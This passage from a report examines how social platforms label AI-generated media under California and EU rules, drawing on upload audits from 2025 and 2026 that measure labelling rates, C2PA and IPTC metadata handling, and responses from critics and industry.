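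These duties don't require platforms to look for AI content that has no provenance data. SB 1000, another law signed on the same day, limits provenance data to information in a format that complies or is interoperable with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). C2PA is an obvious candidate, but a watermark that only TikTok can read probably wouldn't qualify. SB 1000 also requires AI companies to follow widely recognised standards when they mark their output. Becker was concerned that they might otherwise choose formats that platforms had no duty to read.

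*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) mentions a ban on "the deletion of a digital watermark", apparently a reference to AB 2713. That law's ban applies only to large platforms, so it doesn't stop a user from removing a manifest before uploading a file.

The EU's Digital Services Act focuses more on deception than on metadata. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok, LinkedIn, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. These platforms must assess the systemic risks their services create and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. One measure, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to prominently mark generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Platforms should also give users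 an easy way to indicate such content.

The measure is one of several that a platform may adopt where relevant, so the Digital Services Act doesn't impose a general duty to label AI content. It also doesn't require platforms to read or preserve C2PA manifests, though the marks that AI companies must now add under Article 50(2) of the AI Act could help platforms find deepfakes. A platform could meet California's requirements by displaying the credential on an AI-generated cartoon, even if it missed an unsigned deepfake of a politician. The Digital Services Act measure would apply to the deepfake but generally not to the cartoon.

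## How much AI-generated media gets labelled, and where does the label fail?

California's requirements for platforms don't begin until January 2027, and the platforms' own totals don't include the AI content they miss. Outside testers have estimated how much is missed by uploading files they generated with AI and checking which ones got a label. In the largest of these tests, in October 2025, five platforms labelled 33% of the uploads. In a September 2026 test, four platforms labelled 61%, but that test was much smaller and used a wider range of AI tools, which may explain part of the difference.

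### October 2025: one video and 516 posts

Reporters for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) made a video with OpenAI's Sora and confirmed that it carried Content Credentials issued by OpenAI. They posted it with default settings to Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. All eight platforms stripped the credentials, and only YouTube added a notice for viewers. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI, and was in the video's description, which viewers had to click to see.

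One video is too small a sample to establish a labelling rate, and several of these platforms had never promised to label it. Meta and Pinterest had committed to using the standard only for images, X had left the coalition after Elon Musk bought the company, and Snapchat seemed to have no connection with it. The failures at TikTok and LinkedIn are more serious because both had said they would use credentials to label AI video. The stripping of credentials is also harder to dismiss because it happened on every platform.

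The same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported a much larger audit. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled content from its in-app tool but none of the other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, which poor coordination between companies can't explain.

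### March 2026: two ways to score 67%

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only one of the five platforms that hadn't improved since October.

LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score but missed content from different companies. IPTC's analysis of the results found that LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but not from Google.

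These results also imply that the sample was split about equally between Meta, Google and OpenAI. If LinkedIn missed only Meta's files and scored 67%, Meta's files made up the other 33%. Pinterest's score implies the same share for Google if Pinterest caught everything from Meta, which leaves about a third for OpenAI.

The 67% therefore depends on the mix of tools and isn't the chance that a given image will get a label. If all the images had come from ChatGPT, both platforms would have labelled 100% of them. LinkedIn would also have labelled 100% if they had all come from Gemini, but Pinterest would have labelled none.

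IPTC traces the differences to the kinds of metadata that each generator writes and each platform reads. Google and OpenAI put the digital source type inside a C2PA manifest, but they follow different versions of the specification. Meta puts the same code in ordinary IPTC metadata. On the reading side, IPTC inferred the following from the labels:

- LinkedIn reads C2PA manifests and ignores IPTC metadata, so it misses Meta's files.
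- Pinterest reads both, but its software can't handle the more complex assertions in Google's manifests.
- Instagram seems to read IPTC metadata and ignore C2PA, although Meta says it uses both.
- TikTok and YouTube don't read the IPTC field.

IPTC recommends that AI companies write both a C2PA manifest and the simpler IPTC code into their files. If its diagnosis is right, this could have raised the labelling rates on LinkedIn and Pinterest to 100% without changes to either platform, because LinkedIn would have found a manifest in Meta's files and Pinterest would have found the IPTC code in Google's. The advice is easy to follow, and a company can do so without waiting for anyone else. However, a platform that trusts the unsigned IPTC field could put an AI label on a genuine photograph that someone has tagged falsely.

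Writing both wouldn't fix everything. Instagram applied only 15 labels in total, so if a third of its 105 images came from its parent company, Meta, it missed at least 20 of those 35, even though they carried the kind of metadata it seems to read. Indicator found that the device used for the upload also affected the result, possibly because some phones or apps re-encode a file before sending it, so the platform never receives the original metadata.

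### September 2026: 36 labels from 59 uploads

The most detailed results come from Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded their 17 test files from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos among them to YouTube, for a total of 59 uploads. They posted each file publicly from an empty account with standard settings, waited 24 hours and recorded whether the platform had labelled it by itself.

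| Tool | Verifiable C2PA manifest | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Yes | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 7 of 7 |
| Grok | Yes | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 6 of 7 |
| CapCut | Yes | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 7 |
| Adobe Firefly | Yes | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 7 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 4 of 7 |
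| Runway | Yes | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | – | 2 of 3 |
| HappyHorse | No | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Meta AI | No | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | – | 2 of 3 |
| Luma | No | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 7 |
| Kling AI | No | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 7 |
| **Total** | | **14 of 17 (82%)** | **10 of 17 (59%)** | **7 of 17 (41%)** | **5 of 8 (63%)** | **36 of 59 (61%)** |

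Seven of the 36 labels, six on Instagram and one on YouTube, seem to have appeared only in the post's description. Without them, the share falls to 49%, which is closer to what someone scrolling through a feed would see.

Each platform labelled everything from its own company's tool: Meta AI on Instagram, CapCut on TikTok, Grok on X and Gemini on YouTube. This is an improvement on October 2025, when Google and Meta often failed to label output from their own tools. Platforms now mainly fail to label files from other companies' tools. TikTok labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, although both had a valid manifest and OpenAI sits on the same steering committee as TikTok.

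Instagram shows the clearest change since March. In the September test, it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies in Indicator's March audit. The sample is tiny, but if Instagram still labelled only 14% of such files, it would be extremely unlikely to label all five. TikTok labelled three out of five and YouTube one out of two, and their changes since March could easily be chance. The September test didn't include LinkedIn or Pinterest, so the March audit remains the best evidence on them.

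Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded the posts where they could, to see what was left in the files. The platforms had stripped most of the original metadata, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools detect had generally survived. TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded files, where the Content Credentials checker could read it. YouTube's downloads sometimes contained C2PA data as well. Someone who downloads a labelled TikTok video can therefore now confirm the label outside TikTok, but will probably not find the generator's original record.

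X and Instagram have both announced changes since the test. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in November that X was testing an automated way to detect and tag posts that may be AI-generated. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 2 December that Instagram was making creators more responsible for labelling their AI images and videos. A test like the September one wouldn't measure any benefit from Instagram's change, because it counts only the labels that platforms add themselves.

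### What triggers a label

In September, platforms labelled 28 of the 38 uploads that had a verifiable manifest (74%) and eight of the 21 that didn't (38%). The gap suggests that manifests help, but it doesn't measure how well C2PA works by itself, because the tools in the two groups differ in other ways. Some of the signed files also carried a SynthID watermark, and some models may produce pictures that are easier for a detector to recognise.

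A platform can label a post because it read a manifest, found IPTC metadata, recognised output from its own tool or ran a detector on the pixels. The manifest isn't always responsible, since the researchers found no machine-readable signal in the Luma files, yet YouTube labelled the video, probably because of its own detector, and Instagram labelled the image. Instagram's note in the description reads "Likely made with AI", which sounds like a detector's estimate. Adobe's two files seem to have received the same kind of note on Instagram, so a detector may have flagged them even though each contained a usable manifest.

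X is no longer a member of the coalition and doesn't say how it detects AI content. It labelled seven files, all of which had a manifest, and none of the six files without one. This suggests that X reads Content Credentials from some companies, though it missed those from Adobe and CapCut.

The September test shows how often platforms label AI files that are uploaded intact. It doesn't show how many of those labels depended on Content Credentials, because it didn't compare matching files with and without a C2PA manifest.

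### Posts already in circulation

Upload tests use files straight from the generator, but a deepfake in someone's feed may already have passed through an editing app, a messaging service and another platform. Any of these could have stripped its metadata, if it had any.

Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. They searched for 15 words related to risks that the EU's Digital Services Act covers, such as "war", "trump" and "migrants", and five related to AI, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts by hand.

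The researchers based their definition of a deepfake on guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2026. The content had to look like a genuine recording of something that exists or plausibly could, and be liable to be taken as authentic. They judged this as someone with low digital literacy would after watching the post once at normal speed. They found 75 deepfakes, including fabricated war footage and fake segments inside longer compilation videos. The deepfakes for which they had view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

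The searches for risky topics returned 43 of the 75 posts, and 14 of those 43 (33%) had an AI label from the platform's labelling system. With so few posts, the true rate could be from about 20% to 48% based on sampling error alone.

Creators may have added some of these labels, although the study's abstract calls them "platform-applied". X and YouTube don't show who added a label. In the full collection, creators had added 42% of the labels on Instagram and 37% on TikTok, where the researchers could tell who added them. The share of deepfakes that platforms identified on their own may therefore be lower than 33%.

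The 61% and 33% figures measure different things, so the difference between them can't all be attributed to stripping. The 61% is the share of fresh files that platforms labelled automatically within a day. Nearly all of those files had readable signals, and they included ordinary scenes, such as a realistic picture of a person walking down a street. The 33% is the share of deepfakes on sensitive topics that had a label from any source, on posts of various ages. Lost metadata probably accounts for some of the gap, but so do unsigned tools, posts that predate the current detection systems and people who don't want a label.

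Posts from the AI-related searches had notably higher labelling rates, so labels seem to work best where viewers already have a clue that the media is AI-generated. Someone who writes "madewithai" in a caption has little reason to hide this, and may well have declared it to the platform too.

The 33% is based only on posts that showed clear signs of being AI-generated, so the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they had marked as unclear or as showing no signs of AI had a platform's AI label. Either the platforms had information that the researchers lacked, or they had mislabelled genuine posts.

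Automatic labelling appears to have grown. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a study of automated AI accounts on TikTok in August 2025 by the research group AI Forensics. Creators had labelled 30% of those posts and TikTok only 1%, so TikTok had added about one label in 30. A year later, it seems to have added most of the labels in the new collection. That is a large shift, though the two samples are very different.

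### The critics and the industry's replies

The research organisation RAND published *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security* in June 2026. According to *Content Credentials (C2PA)*, a guide from the influencer-marketing company Make Influence, RAND argues that C2PA succeeds only if every step from capture to display follows the standard, which it considers unrealistic in an open system where most platforms recompress uploads. This objection would still hold if C2PA fixed all the security flaws that Golaszewski and colleagues identified, because a secure signature is no use once the manifest is gone.

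The upload tests support RAND's argument more on preservation than on labelling. Instagram labelled all 11 signed files in September, and the TikTok test showed that a recompressed copy can still carry a readable record, in this case of TikTok's own label. But RAND's argument covers the entire chain, and a deepfake can lose its manifest long before it reaches a platform that would have read it.

Other critics think the companies could do much more and have chosen not to. Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organisation WITNESS, told Indicator in October 2025 that technology executives weren't taking seriously the damage to public trust in images. After the March audit, his colleague Bruna Martins dos Santos said the whole sector still needed a common approach. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator the results confirmed that nobody could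 take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously. He argued that consistent labelling requires coordination, which the platforms seemed unwilling or unable to provide.

The industry replied in October 2025, so its comments address the first tests and not Harris or RAND. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, conceded to Indicator that platforms display credentials inconsistently. Parsons said that many read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Andrew Jenks, C2PA's executive chair, told The Washington Post that users must have access to information about how content was made, and that the industry had to keep evolving to make this possible. Google spokesperson Christa Muldoon called Content Credentials one part of the company's strategy and said adoption would take time.

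Parsons also predicted that more platforms would start displaying the information in the coming months, which was right on the whole. Four of the five platforms in Indicator's audit had improved by March, and Instagram had apparently caught up by September. "Adoption takes time" therefore describes what happened fairly, but it's a weaker excuse for the remaining failures, because in March LinkedIn was ignoring a metadata field that Pinterest could already read, and Pinterest couldn't parse manifests that LinkedIn could. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will to prioritise it.

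Quinn may underestimate the work, since platforms process huge numbers of files in many formats and the specification keeps changing. Claire Leibowicz of Partnership on AI asked companies to identify any specific technical obstacles so that others could help solve them. Their answers could settle the question, but neither Jenks nor Muldoon named an obstacle in the statements the Post published.
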